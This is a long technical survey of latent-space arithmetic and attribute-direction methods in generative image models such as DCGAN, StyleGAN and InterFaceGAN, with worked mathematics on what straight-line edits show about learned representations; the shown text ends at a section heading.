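# Latent-space arithmetic in generative image models and what it shows about learned representations

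## Generators, latent codes and the first face arithmetic

Latent-space arithmetic is a way of changing a computer-generated picture by adding, subtracting and scaling the lists of numbers, or vectors, from which a model makes its pictures. Adding a suitable vector to the one behind a portrait gives the face a smile, and subtracting another removes its glasses. *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) gives the standard early example, a smiling man produced from the vectors behind smiling women, neutral women and neutral men. Many people have taken such edits as proof that the model has learned smiling, glasses or age as separate, meaningful properties of faces. Whether the edits prove this depends on how the vectors relate to the pictures, and so on how the model learned to make pictures.

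### Generators and how they learn

A generator is a neural network that turns a vector of numbers, the latent code, into an image. We can write this as $x = G(z)$, where $z$ is the code, $G$ the generator and $x$ the image. The code had 100 entries in the 2015 experiment and has 512 in some later models, while an image has thousands or millions of pixel values. Nobody gives any single entry a meaning in advance. A model's latent space is the set of all its possible codes. According to *GAN Inversion* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), codes close together in that space yield similar images.

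To get a new picture, one draws a code at random from the prior and runs the generator on it. The prior is a fixed probability distribution, usually a Gaussian (the bell curve in many dimensions), that the designers choose before training. It contains no information about faces or anything else, so any order in the latent space must come from the network and its training. The prior also determines which region of the latent space training covers. The generator will still return a picture for a code far outside this region, but training has done nothing to make that picture good. This matters for arithmetic because a sum of codes can easily fall outside the region.

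Two kinds of model dominated the early work. The generative adversarial network, or GAN, starts from the difficulty of scoring a generated picture. A person can see whether a face looks real, but training needs derivatives, and, as Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders*, nobody can differentiate a person's judgement. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, gave the job to a second network, the discriminator $D$, whose output $D(x)$ is the estimated probability that $x$ is a real training image. Training alternates between the two networks. One step adjusts the discriminator so that it separates real images from generated ones more accurately, and the next adjusts the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the pair to counterfeiters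 and police. Both steps act on the same quantity:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $x$ runs over real images, $z$ runs over draws from the prior, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. They prove that, with unlimited network capacity, the best possible generator produces images with exactly the distribution of the real ones, and the discriminator can then do no better than output one half every time. The formula scores only the images, with no term for smiling or glasses and none that favours one arrangement of codes over another.

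*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the other kind, the variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns by reconstructing images. An encoder network takes a real image and returns a Gaussian distribution over codes, with a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for every entry. Training draws one code from that distribution, $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise. A decoder network, the generator, then turns the code back into an image. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution moves away from the prior.

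Because of the noise, the decoder has to return roughly the right image for a region of codes around $\mu$, and the penalty keeps the regions for different images close together. According to *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017), the penalty makes the latent space more homogeneous, so that it generalises better to unseen data. Without the noise and the penalty, the model is an ordinary autoencoder, which compresses an image through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it.

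### From a photograph to a code

A VAE has an encoder from the start, so it can supply a code for any photograph. A standard GAN has none, since its training only ever runs from code to image. For pictures that the GAN itself produced this is no obstacle: whoever drew the code still has it. A photograph from outside has no known code, and Creswell and Bharath (2018), in *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network*, proposed to search for one, a procedure they call inversion. Xia and colleagues write the problem as

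$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; \ell(G(z), x)$$

which asks for the code whose picture differs least from the photograph $x$, with $\ell$ as a measure of difference between images. One can solve it by optimisation, starting from some code and improving it step by step, or train an encoder afterwards for the finished generator, or let such an encoder make a first guess and then refine it. In their 2021 survey Xia and colleagues found that the trained encoders were fast but sometimes lost the identity of a face, while optimisation reproduced the photograph better at a much higher computing cost. With $z^*$ in hand, an editor can add a smile vector to a real person's portrait just as to a generated one. A faithful reconstruction does not guarantee that the edit will work well, though. That depends mainly, on their account, on which latent space holds the code.

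Some generators have more than one latent space. StyleGAN, a face generator that Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) presented in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, has two that matter here. Z is the space of the random input $z$, a vector of 512 numbers drawn from a fixed distribution. A small eight-layer network, the mapping network, transforms each $z$ into another vector of 512 numbers, $w$, in the space W. The vector $w$ then controls the rest of the generator at every level of detail. Codes in Z have to follow the fixed distribution, but training shapes how they spread out in W. Karras and colleagues argue that this freedom lets W take a straighter, less tangled shape. Because the mapping network is nonlinear, adding a vector in Z is a different operation from adding one in W, even on the same face.

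### Smiling woman minus neutral woman plus neutral man

The face experiment was modelled on an earlier result with word vectors. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) found in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* that in the word vectors of a neural language model, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector very close to "queen". The match is a little less striking than it sounds, because the search for the closest word excludes the three input words, as Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) mention in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*.

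Radford and colleagues asked whether the codes of an image generator have a similar structure. Their paper was mainly about DCGAN, a GAN design that used convolutional layers (which apply the same small filters all over an image) and trained more stably than earlier attempts. The generator's input was a vector of 100 numbers, each drawn uniformly from a fixed range instead of from the usual Gaussian. For the face version, they searched the web for people's names and collected 3 million pictures of 10,000 people. They then used a face detector to cut out about 350,000 faces of sufficient resolution. The generator trained on these crops without labels for expression, glasses or sex.

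The arithmetic came after training, with the network frozen. Radford and colleagues took generated faces that showed a visual concept, such as "smiling woman", and kept the codes behind them. They did the same for neutral women and neutral men, averaged the codes within each group, and computed

$$y = \bar{z}_{\text{smiling woman}} - \bar{z}_{\text{neutral woman}} + \bar{z}_{\text{neutral man}}$$

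where the bar marks an average. Then they gave $y$ to the generator as if it were an ordinary code, and out came a smiling man. A second example in the same style used men with glasses, men without glasses and women without glasses, and produced a woman with glasses.

The first two terms of the equation give the difference between smiling and neutral women, which is a candidate for a "smile" vector. The third term, a neutral man, is a new starting point that played no part in finding that vector. The experiment therefore tests whether the vector that separates two groups of women also turns a neutral man into a smiling one.

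The 2015 paper reported that results were unstable with a single code per concept but consistent with the average of three, presumably because averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to each face. The well-known equation therefore describes averages of small groups, and the 2015 evidence was, if anything, against its holding for individual faces.

Checking the result also works differently for faces than for words. For words, one searches a finite vocabulary for the word closest to the result and sees whether it is the expected one. A generator needs no search, because it turns $y$ itself into a new picture. This makes the test harder in one respect, since $y$ has to be a code that the generator turns into a believable face. The test is also less strict, because a person judges whether the picture counts as a smiling man. The result would still pass if his hair or age differed from those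 of the three who went into the sum.

The published figure shows eight other pictures around the one for $y$. Radford and colleagues made each of them by adding random noise of up to 0.25 in either direction to $y$ and running the generator again. The scripts in *GANspection* (Ayyubi, 2019) use codes with entries between −1 and 1 for this family of models, so the noise is considerable but not drastic. All eight pictures are variants of the central one, which suggests that $y$ was not just a lucky point surrounded by codes that produce nonsense.

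Applying the same sums directly to the images' pixels produced a noisy overlap of several faces, because the faces do not line up. Subtracting a neutral woman's photograph from a smiling woman's leaves a pattern of light and dark where those two women's mouths, eyes and hair happen to be. If that pattern is added to a photograph of a man whose head sits a little to the left, it makes a smudge beside his mouth. The sum in the latent space gave a coherent face with the mouth in the right place, so the generator must do more than blend pictures. The comparison does not show how much of this result comes from an orderly latent space and how much from a generator that turns almost any code in the usual region into a coherent face.

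In the last demonstration, Radford and colleagues formed a "turn" vector from four averaged samples of faces looking left and faces looking right. When they added this vector to random faces in gradually changing amounts, the heads rotated. They report that this worked reliably. In one way it is better evidence than the smiling man, because the starting faces were drawn at random rather than chosen, and the intermediate steps show a gradual change along a line, while the equation shows only an end point. It is also closer to how people have used such vectors since, as reusable directions that they can add to any face in larger or smaller amounts.

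### What the authors concluded, and on what evidence

Radford and colleagues concluded that their generators have arithmetic properties that make it easy to manipulate many meaningful qualities of an image, and that the latent space models face pose linearly. Earlier networks had learned to control the scale, rotation and position of objects, but they received these properties as inputs. As far as Radford and colleagues knew, nothing similar had appeared before in a model trained without labels. They expected that the method could greatly reduce the amount of data needed to build generators with controllable attributes. They did not claim that the arithmetic proved a separation of factors, though they used the word "disentangling" about another experiment, in which they removed windows from generated bedrooms. They ended by calling for further study of the latent space.

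The evidence for all this was a handful of figures. The paper gives no success rate for the arithmetic, no number of attempts, and no rule for choosing the three examples of each concept. By contrast, Mikolov and colleagues, whose paper made the "king" and "queen" example famous, tested their word vectors on 8,000 questions of the form "good is to better as rough is to what?" Their best vectors gave the right answer to 39.6 percent, far above the small fraction of one percent expected from guessing. A few successful pictures of faces are compatible with a success rate of 20 percent as well as one of 90 percent.

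A few years later, Ayyubi repeated the experiment on a small scale, using trained DCGAN weights that the original authors had released and again averaging three codes per concept. The sum for glasses gave an image that somewhat resembled a woman wearing glasses, and the sum for blonde hair gave a blonde person who was probably a man, but the images were too poor to be sure. On Progressive GAN, a later model with much sharper output, smiling and curly brown hair carried over between men and women as expected, so the effect was not specific to DCGAN. But Ayyubi too showed selected examples and did not count how often the arithmetic worked, so the repetition did little to settle how reliable it was.

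Researchers still use this recipe, including in generators other than the networks that first made it popular. *SCALEX* (2025) repeats the royal example with pictures in a diffusion model, a generator that forms an image by removing noise in many steps. Adding an internal vector for "a portrait of a woman" and subtracting one for "a portrait of a man" changed the sex of a king, a farmer and a scientist. *PolyGandr* (2026), a tool for steering generators, still computes a direction as the difference between the average codes of two groups, such as people with short and long hair. It applies that direction to any starting point, which the paper acknowledges treats the latent space as flat.

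Researchers also still use the arithmetic to test whether a latent space is organised. If it is, simple vector operations should produce sensible changes. *Adapters as Data* (2026) applies this test to a space in which each code represents one person's identity. Differences between two identities produced sensible changes in the face. Adding two codes did not, which the paper attributes to the sum falling outside the natural range of the space. Blending gradually from one person to another worked in the latent space, but it worked just as well on the raw network weights from which the codes came, so a smooth transition alone is weak evidence that learning a latent space has added any order.

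An organised latent space should pass that arithmetic test. The popular converse, that a space which passes must be organised, holds only if a disorganised space would fail. In 2015 the arithmetic worked for smiles, glasses and head turns in a network trained only to produce realistic pictures. That result raises the question of what must be true of the model for the arithmetic to work.

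## Attribute directions and how they are found

The smile vector of 2015 is an early example of an attribute direction, a vector whose addition to a latent code changes one attribute of the image. Later work writes every such edit in the same form:

$$z' = z + \alpha n$$

Here $z$ is the starting code, $n$ the attribute direction and $\alpha$ the step size. Researchers usually scale $n$ to length one, so that $\alpha$ alone sets how far the code moves. If $n$ is a smile direction, a positive $\alpha$ adds a smile and a negative one removes it. The unchanged generator then receives $z'$ in place of $z$. The same $n$ must work for every face, which is a strong assumption about the latent space.

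Guessing a direction rarely works because a random one usually changes several things at once. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space* (Voynov and Babenko, 2020) illustrates this with generated handwritten digits and presents one of five common methods for finding better directions. Two of the five, averaging codes and training a classifier, start from an attribute that a person has chosen and labelled. The other three start from the generator alone, and a person works out afterwards what each direction does.

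### Subtracting average codes

The simplest method repeats the 2015 subtraction of average codes with much larger groups. In *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder*, Hou, Sun and colleagues (2016) took 1,000 photographs with eyeglasses and 1,000 without from CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes. The encoder of their VAE turned each photograph into a code of 100 numbers, and the difference between the two average codes was the eyeglasses vector. Adding it in steps from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ gradually put glasses on a man and on a woman, and subtracting it removed glasses. They did not scale the vector to length one, so $\alpha = 1$ meant the full distance between the two averages.

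When the groups are small, the difference between their averages can be mostly random error. Suppose a code has $d$ independent entries, each with a standard deviation of one. The average of $N$ such codes differs by chance from the true average of its group, so the difference between two averages contains a random part of length about $\sqrt{2d/N}$. In the simple model worked out below, the real difference has a length of about 1.6. With 100 entries and 1,000 images per group, the random part has a length of about 0.45. With three images per group, as in 2015, its length is about 8, five times that of the real difference. The 2015 codes came from a uniform distribution, which shrinks both lengths by about the same factor.

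On this estimate, the 2015 smile vector consisted mostly of accidental differences between six women. It could still seem to work, because nobody checked whether those differences had altered the man's hair or identity, and because faces picked by eye probably smile more clearly than the average smiling face. Averaging three codes at a time also kept the generator's input at a familiar size, since a sum of three such averages has the same spread as a single ordinary code when the codes are independent.

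For some attributes, a program can add the attribute to existing images, which removes most of the accidental differences between images with and without it. To find a "blur" vector, White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, blurred a large set of training photographs with a filter and encoded both the originals and the blurred copies. Every face appears in both groups, so hair, pose and identity largely cancel when one group's average code is subtracted from the other's. Moving codes along this vector, away from blur, sharpened a VAE's soft reconstructions. A vector computed from CelebA's "blurry" label also brightened them, apparently because labellers marked dark photographs as blurry more often.

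White also used these vectors as probes, simple classifiers that read an attribute from a latent code. For example, the dot product of a code with the smile vector gives a smile score, and a threshold on that score determines whether the image is classified as smiling. Averaged over the 40 CelebA attributes, the probes were 86 percent accurate with a VAE and 84 percent with a GAN, compared with 87 percent for the best image classifier in White's comparison. These averages overstate how well the probes work, because many of the attributes are rare and a probe that always outputs "no" does well on those. Smiling is a fairer test because 48 percent of the photographs show it. On that attribute, the VAE probe was 87 percent accurate and the GAN probe only 68 percent.

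The labels can also come from a model, so nobody has to label the photographs. *Unfolding Generative Flows with Koopman Operators* (2025) computes directions for smiling and eyeglasses as differences of means in a newer kind of generator. The labels come from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which assigns them using written prompts.

### The normal of a classifier

The second method trains a linear probe, which places a flat boundary, or hyperplane, in the latent space to separate the codes of smiling faces from those of other faces. The boundary's normal, the vector at right angles to it, points along the shortest path across and serves as $n$.

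The best-known version is InterFaceGAN. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) first tested it on Progressive GAN, whose codes have 512 entries, in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*. They used an ordinary image classifier trained on CelebA to score faces for smiling, age, gender and eyeglasses. For head pose, they used the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth. They generated 500,000 faces from random codes and scored each one. They needed so many partly because Progressive GAN rarely produces a face with glasses.

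For each attribute, Shen and colleagues kept only the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, because the image classifier makes mistakes on borderline cases such as middle-aged people. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the flat boundary with the widest gap between two groups, on a random 70 percent of these 20,000 codes and tested it on the other 30 percent. They gave the SVM only the 512 numbers of each code and a yes-or-no label, not the images. They also tested each boundary on the 480,000 faces left out of the selection. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

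| Test codes | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 with extreme scores | 100.0 | 96.9 | 97.9 | 98.7 | 95.6 |
| 480,000 others | 90.3 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 84.2 | 80.1 |

In 512 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any set of a few hundred codes, however they are labelled, but not 14,000 arbitrarily labelled codes. The table also covers codes that the SVM was not trained on. The codes must therefore contain information about the attributes that a linear probe can extract.

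The second row is the harder test of InterFaceGAN's main assumption, that the attribute score is proportional to $n \cdot z$ and changes sign at the boundary. If that were exactly true and the image classifier made no mistakes, both rows would be 100. In their extended study, *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) examined StyleGAN in more detail and found that flat boundaries separate codes better in W than in Z. They suggest that mistakes on ambiguous faces may explain the weaker results in Z. But a curved boundary would produce the same shortfall, and we cannot tell from these accuracy figures which explanation is right.

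The labels can describe any property that a person or a program can recognise. Shen and colleagues marked 4,000 badly generated faces by hand, trained an SVM on them, and found a "quality" direction along which visible flaws gradually disappeared. For a property that comes in degrees, regression can replace the classifier. *Identity-Preserving Aging and De-Aging of Faces in the StyleGAN Latent Space* (2025) fits a linear function that predicts age from codes in W and uses its coefficients, scaled to length one, as the age direction.

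### When averages and classifiers agree

In the simplest case both methods find the same direction. Let $z$ be a standard Gaussian code, and let the image have the attribute exactly when $n \cdot z > 0$, with $n$ of length one. Call this dot product $t$. The parts of $z$ at right angles to $n$ are independent of $t$, so they average to zero both in the group with the attribute and in the group without it. Along $n$ itself, $t$ follows a bell curve, whose positive half has an average of $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8$ and whose negative half has an average of $-0.8$. The difference between the group means is therefore

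$$\mathbb{E}[z \mid t>0] - \mathbb{E}[z \mid t<0] = 2\sqrt{2/\pi}\; n \approx 1.6\,n$$

A linear probe with enough examples also recovers $n$, so the two results differ only in length. Using only the extreme scores, as InterFaceGAN does, would not change the direction of the mean difference, but with the highest and lowest 2 percent the difference would grow to about $4.8\,n$.

Codes in Z satisfy the Gaussian assumption by design. Codes in W do not, because the mapping network can spread them widely in some directions and narrowly in others. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records these spreads and the correlations between entries. Suppose that the codes $w$ are still Gaussian, now with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and that the attribute switches where $n \cdot (w - \mu) = 0$. The boundary still has the normal $n$, and a good probe will find it. Among codes with a given value of $n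 \cdot (w - \mu)$, however, the average code is displaced from $\mu$ along $\Sigma n$, and the difference of means becomes

$$2\sqrt{2/\pi}\; \frac{\Sigma n}{\sqrt{n^{\top}\Sigma n}}$$

The vectors $n$ and $\Sigma n$ point the same way only if $n$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, meaning that it lies along one of the principal axes of the cloud of codes. For example, suppose a two-dimensional cloud has a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and $n$ runs diagonally between them. Then $\Sigma n$ is proportional to $(9, 1)$, which is about 39 degrees away from $n$. The difference of means is also the covariance times the normal if the codes with and without the attribute form two Gaussian clouds with the same covariance $S$ and no sharp boundary between them. In that case, the best linear classifier has the normal $S^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the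 means of the two clouds.

Moving a code along either the normal $n$ or the mean-difference direction $\Sigma n$ brings it towards the attribute, because $n \cdot \Sigma n$ is positive. Moving along $n$ raises the score fastest for a given distance. Moving along $\Sigma n$ also shifts whatever usually varies with the attribute, which keeps the code closer to where most codes lie. The normal is best for detecting the attribute, while the mean difference describes how typical images with and without it differ. An editor wants a third kind of vector, one that changes the attribute and leaves the rest of the picture alone. Moving along any vector $d$ with $n \cdot d > 0$ eventually crosses the boundary, so a model has many possible smile directions, which differ in what else they change.

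Recent comparisons do not show that one method is always best. *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (2026) compares the SVM normal and the mean difference in the same latent space. Based on example pictures, it finds the SVM normal better for subtle edits such as rosy cheeks and the mean difference better for pronounced ones such as baldness or a beard. For a diffusion model, *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a classifier recognised the target dog breed in 6.2 percent of images made with a mean difference and in 30.5 percent of those made with a learned direction.

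### Directions from the generator alone

Labels limit a search to attributes that somebody has already thought of. In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) instead used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. PCA is of no use in Z, because the prior has the same spread in every direction, but codes in W vary more in some directions than in others. They therefore drew random codes in Z, passed them through StyleGAN's mapping network and computed the principal components of the results. Adding a multiple of one component to an image's code in W then edits the image in the usual way.

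In a face model of StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN, the first component mainly changed gender, and the second mixed gender with head rotation. In all the models tested, only about the first 20 components produced large changes in viewpoint and shape. StyleGAN feeds the code into each layer of the generator separately, so an editor can apply a component to only a few layers. Restricting the second component to the first three layers gave a purer head rotation.

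These components have a structure that random directions lack, as Härkönen and colleagues showed with a model that generates cats. When they fixed the first eight PCA coordinates of a code and randomised the other 504, the cat's pose and the camera angle stayed roughly the same, while the cat's appearance and the background changed. When they randomised the first eight and fixed the rest, the pose changed and the appearance stayed. Fixing eight random directions instead left almost everything free to change, and varying only those eight changed almost nothing.

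PCA, however, ranks directions by how much the codes vary along them, and a direction of large variation may combine several attributes. Härkönen and colleagues noticed this. In *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) confirmed that GANSpace edits can be highly entangled, and got better edits with independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose coordinates are statistically independent rather than just uncorrelated.

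Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, did without samples as well as labels. Their method, SeFa, uses only the weights of the first step that acts on the code. In most GANs that step is linear apart from a constant, $y = Az + b$, with a matrix of weights $A$ and a constant vector $b$. After an edit it gives

$$A(z + \alpha n) + b = y + \alpha A n$$

The first step therefore changes by $\alpha A n$ whatever the starting code was. If $An$ is zero, the edit has no effect at all. SeFa looks for the unit vectors that make $An$ as long as possible, which means maximising

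$$\|An\|^2 = n^{\top} A^{\top} A\, n \quad \text{subject to} \quad n^{\top} n = 1$$

To handle the constraint, one introduces a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ and sets the derivative of $n^{\top}A^{\top}An - \lambda(n^{\top}n - 1)$ to zero. This gives

$$A^{\top}A\,n = \lambda n$$

so every candidate is an eigenvector of $A^{\top}A$. Multiplying both sides by $n^{\top}$ shows that $\|An\|^2 = \lambda$. The best direction is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, the next best at right angles to it has the second largest, and so on. The computation takes less than a second per model. For StyleGAN, Shen and Zhou stack the matrices that carry a code from W into the chosen layers and treat them as one large $A$.

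*OptGAN* (2022) argues that SeFa is approximately PCA on the generator's weights, while GANSpace applies PCA to the codes. The two methods find the same directions for a single linear layer with weight matrix $A$ if the code has equal spread in every direction. The layer's output then varies most along $An$, where $n$ is the top eigenvector of $A^{\top}A$, and mapping that component back to the latent space by regression returns $n$. Härkönen and colleagues used this kind of regression for BigGAN, a GAN that generates images of a chosen class and has no W space. In StyleGAN the methods differ, because GANSpace measures how widely the codes in W spread, and SeFa measures how strongly the layers respond to a change in the code.

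A long $An$ guarantees a large change after the first step, but the later, nonlinear layers determine what the change looks like. Shen and Zhou asked ten annotators about the top 50 directions for each group of layers in five StyleGAN models. For the lowest layers, the annotators judged that only 9 to 15 directions, depending on the model, produced obvious or meaningful changes. On Progressive GAN, SeFa failed to separate eyeglasses from gender. Its direction for glasses was the same as its direction for gender, and it raised the gender score by 0.55 but the glasses score by only 0.09. InterFaceGAN's labelled direction raised the glasses score by 0.24. Shen and Zhou explain that glasses are too small a variation to meet SeFa's criterion.

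The last of the five methods makes distinctness the goal of training. Voynov and Babenko train a set of vectors together with a second network, the reconstructor, while the generator stays fixed. At each step they draw a code $z$, one of the vectors $v_k$ and a shift $\varepsilon$ between −6 and 6, and they generate two pictures, $G(z)$ and $G(z + \varepsilon v_k)$. The reconstructor receives only the pictures and has to estimate which vector they used and how far they moved. Training adjusts the vectors and the reconstructor to reduce

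$$L_{\text{class}}(k, \hat{k}) + 0.25\,|\varepsilon - \hat{\varepsilon}|$$

where the hats mark the reconstructor's estimates and the first term penalises a wrong choice of vector. The vectors move towards directions whose effects are easy to tell apart. Voynov and Babenko had to fix the length of the vectors, because training otherwise made them so long that nearly every code led to the same picture. The second term has a related purpose. It rules out directions that jump abruptly to one fixed image.

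Across four generators, the reconstructor identified the learned directions with 85 to 99 percent accuracy, compared with 46 to 85 percent for random directions. Eleven assessors with a machine-learning background then judged whether each direction worked consistently for different codes and changed a single, easily understood factor. On handwritten digits, 47 percent of the judgements were positive for learned directions and 6 percent for random ones. On celebrity faces the figures were 30 and 29 percent, so the training brought almost no improvement. On BigGAN the learned directions scored 69 percent and the plain coordinate axes 66 percent. Directions that are easy to tell apart are therefore not always easy to understand. The method did find a direction that removes the background from BigGAN's pictures, which few people would have thought to label in advance.

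### Naming a direction afterwards

A search without labels produces a numbered list of vectors, which a person then has to name. Härkönen and colleagues built an interface for this, in which the user moves sliders, watches the picture change and types in a name. *SCALEX* notes that unsupervised methods for diffusion models still rely on manual inspection to interpret directions, which makes them hard to use on a large scale. With labels, the direction has a name from the start, but the name may be wrong. An SVM returns a normal for any set of labels, even if the generator does not represent the labeled attribute in any orderly way. How far the name can be trusted therefore depends on how accurately the SVM classifies new codes and how well edits along the normal change the attribute.

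In *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) studied how far people agree about unnamed directions, using a BigGAN trained on pictures of places. For each of 64 random codes, they computed 20 directions that changed the activations of one layer as little as possible. They applied these 1,280 directions to four kinds of scene (cottages, kitchens, lakes and outdoor markets) and showed the before and after images to online workers. The workers wrote 5,120 descriptions of the main changes in their own words.

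After cleaning, the descriptions contained 2,800 distinct terms, 1,372 of which occurred more than once. One description mentioned snow, an electric blue sky, eerie dark clouds and cold. Few such directions have an obvious one-word name, even though the selection was meant to keep the changes specific.

In a separate comparison, ten people described each of 600 of these layer-based directions, 600 random ones and 600 from GANSpace. Descriptions of the GANSpace directions used more words than those of the random ones but were slightly less similar in meaning. The similarity scores were 0.343 for GANSpace, 0.375 for random directions and 0.393 for layer-based ones. These differences are small, but they suggest that viewers may perceive a direction differently even when it plays a large role in the generator.

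Schwettmann and colleagues then separated the mixed directions into directions for single words. They assumed that the direction for "tall red building" is roughly the sum of the directions for "tall", "red" and "building", and solved for the word vectors by linear regression over all the descriptions. To test a word, they showed people an original image and four edited versions, only one of which used that word's vector, and asked which version showed the concept. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. On codes not used in the fitting, people chose correctly 66 percent of the time, and 94 percent of the words did better than chance. The directions still depended heavily on the kind of scene in which people named them, and accuracy fell to 39 percent when the test image showed a different kind. For averages of two word vectors, accuracy was 44 percent.

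### Scoring an edit

Most studies of faces score edits by running an attribute classifier on a few thousand images before and after editing, then averaging the change in score. Shen and colleagues did this with 2,000 generated faces for each model. On Progressive GAN, the smile direction raised the smile score by 0.60, and the pose direction raised the pose score by 0.53.

The same run also measures the change in other attributes. InterFaceGAN's glasses direction raised the glasses score by 0.24 on this model, but it raised the score for "male" by 0.37. A test of glasses alone would have shown a modest success and missed the larger change in gender. The effects are also asymmetric. The glasses direction raised the age score by 0.19, while the age direction raised the glasses score by only 0.08. The angle between the two directions is the same whichever attribute is edited, so it cannot express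 this difference.

Such a score depends on the classifier. InterFaceGAN appears to use the same image classifier to label the faces and to score the edits. If the classifier mistakes shadows around the eyes for glasses, for example, a direction that adds those shadows would score well as a glasses direction. The score also doesn't measure side effects for which the classifier has no label, such as a changed background.

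For faces, a second check is whether the edited picture still shows the same person. Shen and colleagues ran the images from before and after each edit through a face recognition network, which turns a face into 256 numbers, and measured the distance between the results on a scale from 0 to 1. In StyleGAN's W space, the distance was lowest for smiling, at 0.21, and highest for head pose, at 0.46. Gender edits scored 0.40. Turning the head does not change who the person is, so part of the head pose score must reflect the network's difficulty with unusual angles. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing two directions for the same attribute than for comparing smiles with head turns.

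Other measures apply to any kind of image. *Unfolding Generative Flows with Koopman Operators* evaluates its edits with CLIP and with LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images. Shen and Zhou obtained 7.36 for SeFa and 7.43 for GANSpace on the same StyleGAN model, and they point out that FID depends mostly on the generator, so it is a weak test of the direction itself. In their other tests, SeFa had a higher re-classification score than GANSpace, 0.38 against 0.33, and people preferred its edits 59 percent of the time.

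All these results also depend on the step size $\alpha$. A larger $\alpha$ usually strengthens both the intended change and the side effects, so a direction can look cleaner because it has a weaker effect overall. Even at the same $\alpha$, two directions of length one can have effects of very different strength. A fair comparison would first adjust the step sizes until both directions change the target attribute equally, then compare the side effects.

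## Linearity and the limits of straight-line edits

The edit $z' = z + \alpha n$ moves a latent code along a straight line. People often explain its success by calling the latent space "linear", but they use the word for at least four claims: local additivity, a flat boundary, a common direction and non-interference. To compare these claims, let $s(z)$ be the score of an attribute, such as smiling, in the image $G(z)$.

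Local additivity means that two small edits together have nearly the same effect as the sum of their separate effects. For any smooth generator this follows from the first-order approximation

$$G(z + \epsilon u + \delta v) \approx G(z) + \epsilon J u + \delta J v$$

where $u$ and $v$ are any two directions, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are small step sizes, and $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the pixels with respect to the entries of the code. A smooth network with random weights satisfies it too, so local additivity is no evidence that a model has learned anything. And because $J$ changes from code to code, a direction that adds a smile to one face may do something else to another.

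InterFaceGAN uses linear probes to test whether a flat boundary, or hyperplane, separates latent codes with an attribute from those without it. This test shows only which side of the boundary a code is on, not how fast the attribute changes as the code moves.

A common direction is a fixed vector $n$ that changes the attribute in the same way from every starting code. An attribute with such a direction is linearly encoded, and the linear representation hypothesis extends a similar claim to neural networks in general. In symbols, the difference $s(z + \alpha n) - s(z)$ depends on $\alpha$ alone. If the score is continuous, it must then have the form

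$$s(z) = \lambda\, (n \cdot z) + h(z_\perp)$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant, $z_\perp$ is the part of $z$ at right angles to $n$, and $h$ can be any continuous function. Since $h$ is free, the boundary need not be flat. Write $t$ for the coordinate along $n$ and $u$ for one at right angles to it. The score $t + u^2 - 1$ has a common direction, but its boundary is a parabola. The score $t\,e^u$ has a flat boundary at $t = 0$, but the same step raises it 2.7 times as much for a face with $u = 1$ as for one with $u = 0$. So high probe accuracy does not establish a common direction, and low accuracy does not rule one out.

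Non-interference means that each edit has the effect it would have alone and leaves the other attributes unchanged. In the idealised model of Shen and colleagues, every attribute has a score $s_i = \lambda_i\, (n_i \cdot z)$, which gives it a flat boundary and a common direction. A step of $\alpha$ along $n_1$ still changes the second score by $\alpha \lambda_2\, (n_1 \cdot n_2)$, so the two edits avoid interference only if $n_1$ and $n_2$ are at right angles.

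The 2015 face arithmetic needs a common direction and some non-interference, because the smile vector found with women has to work on a man without changing his sex. White points out that such sums are symmetric. Smiling woman minus neutral woman plus neutral man can also be read as adding a "man" vector (neutral man minus neutral woman) to a smiling woman, so each sum tests two vectors. But it tests them in only one part of the latent space, and a common direction has to work everywhere. The arithmetic does not need a flat boundary, because it does not depend on which side of a hyperplane a code lies. Local additivity cannot explain the arithmetic, because the step is too large. In a Gaussian space with 100 dimensions, the difference between two averages of three codes has a length of about 8, while the codes themselves have a length of about 10.

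### The length of a code

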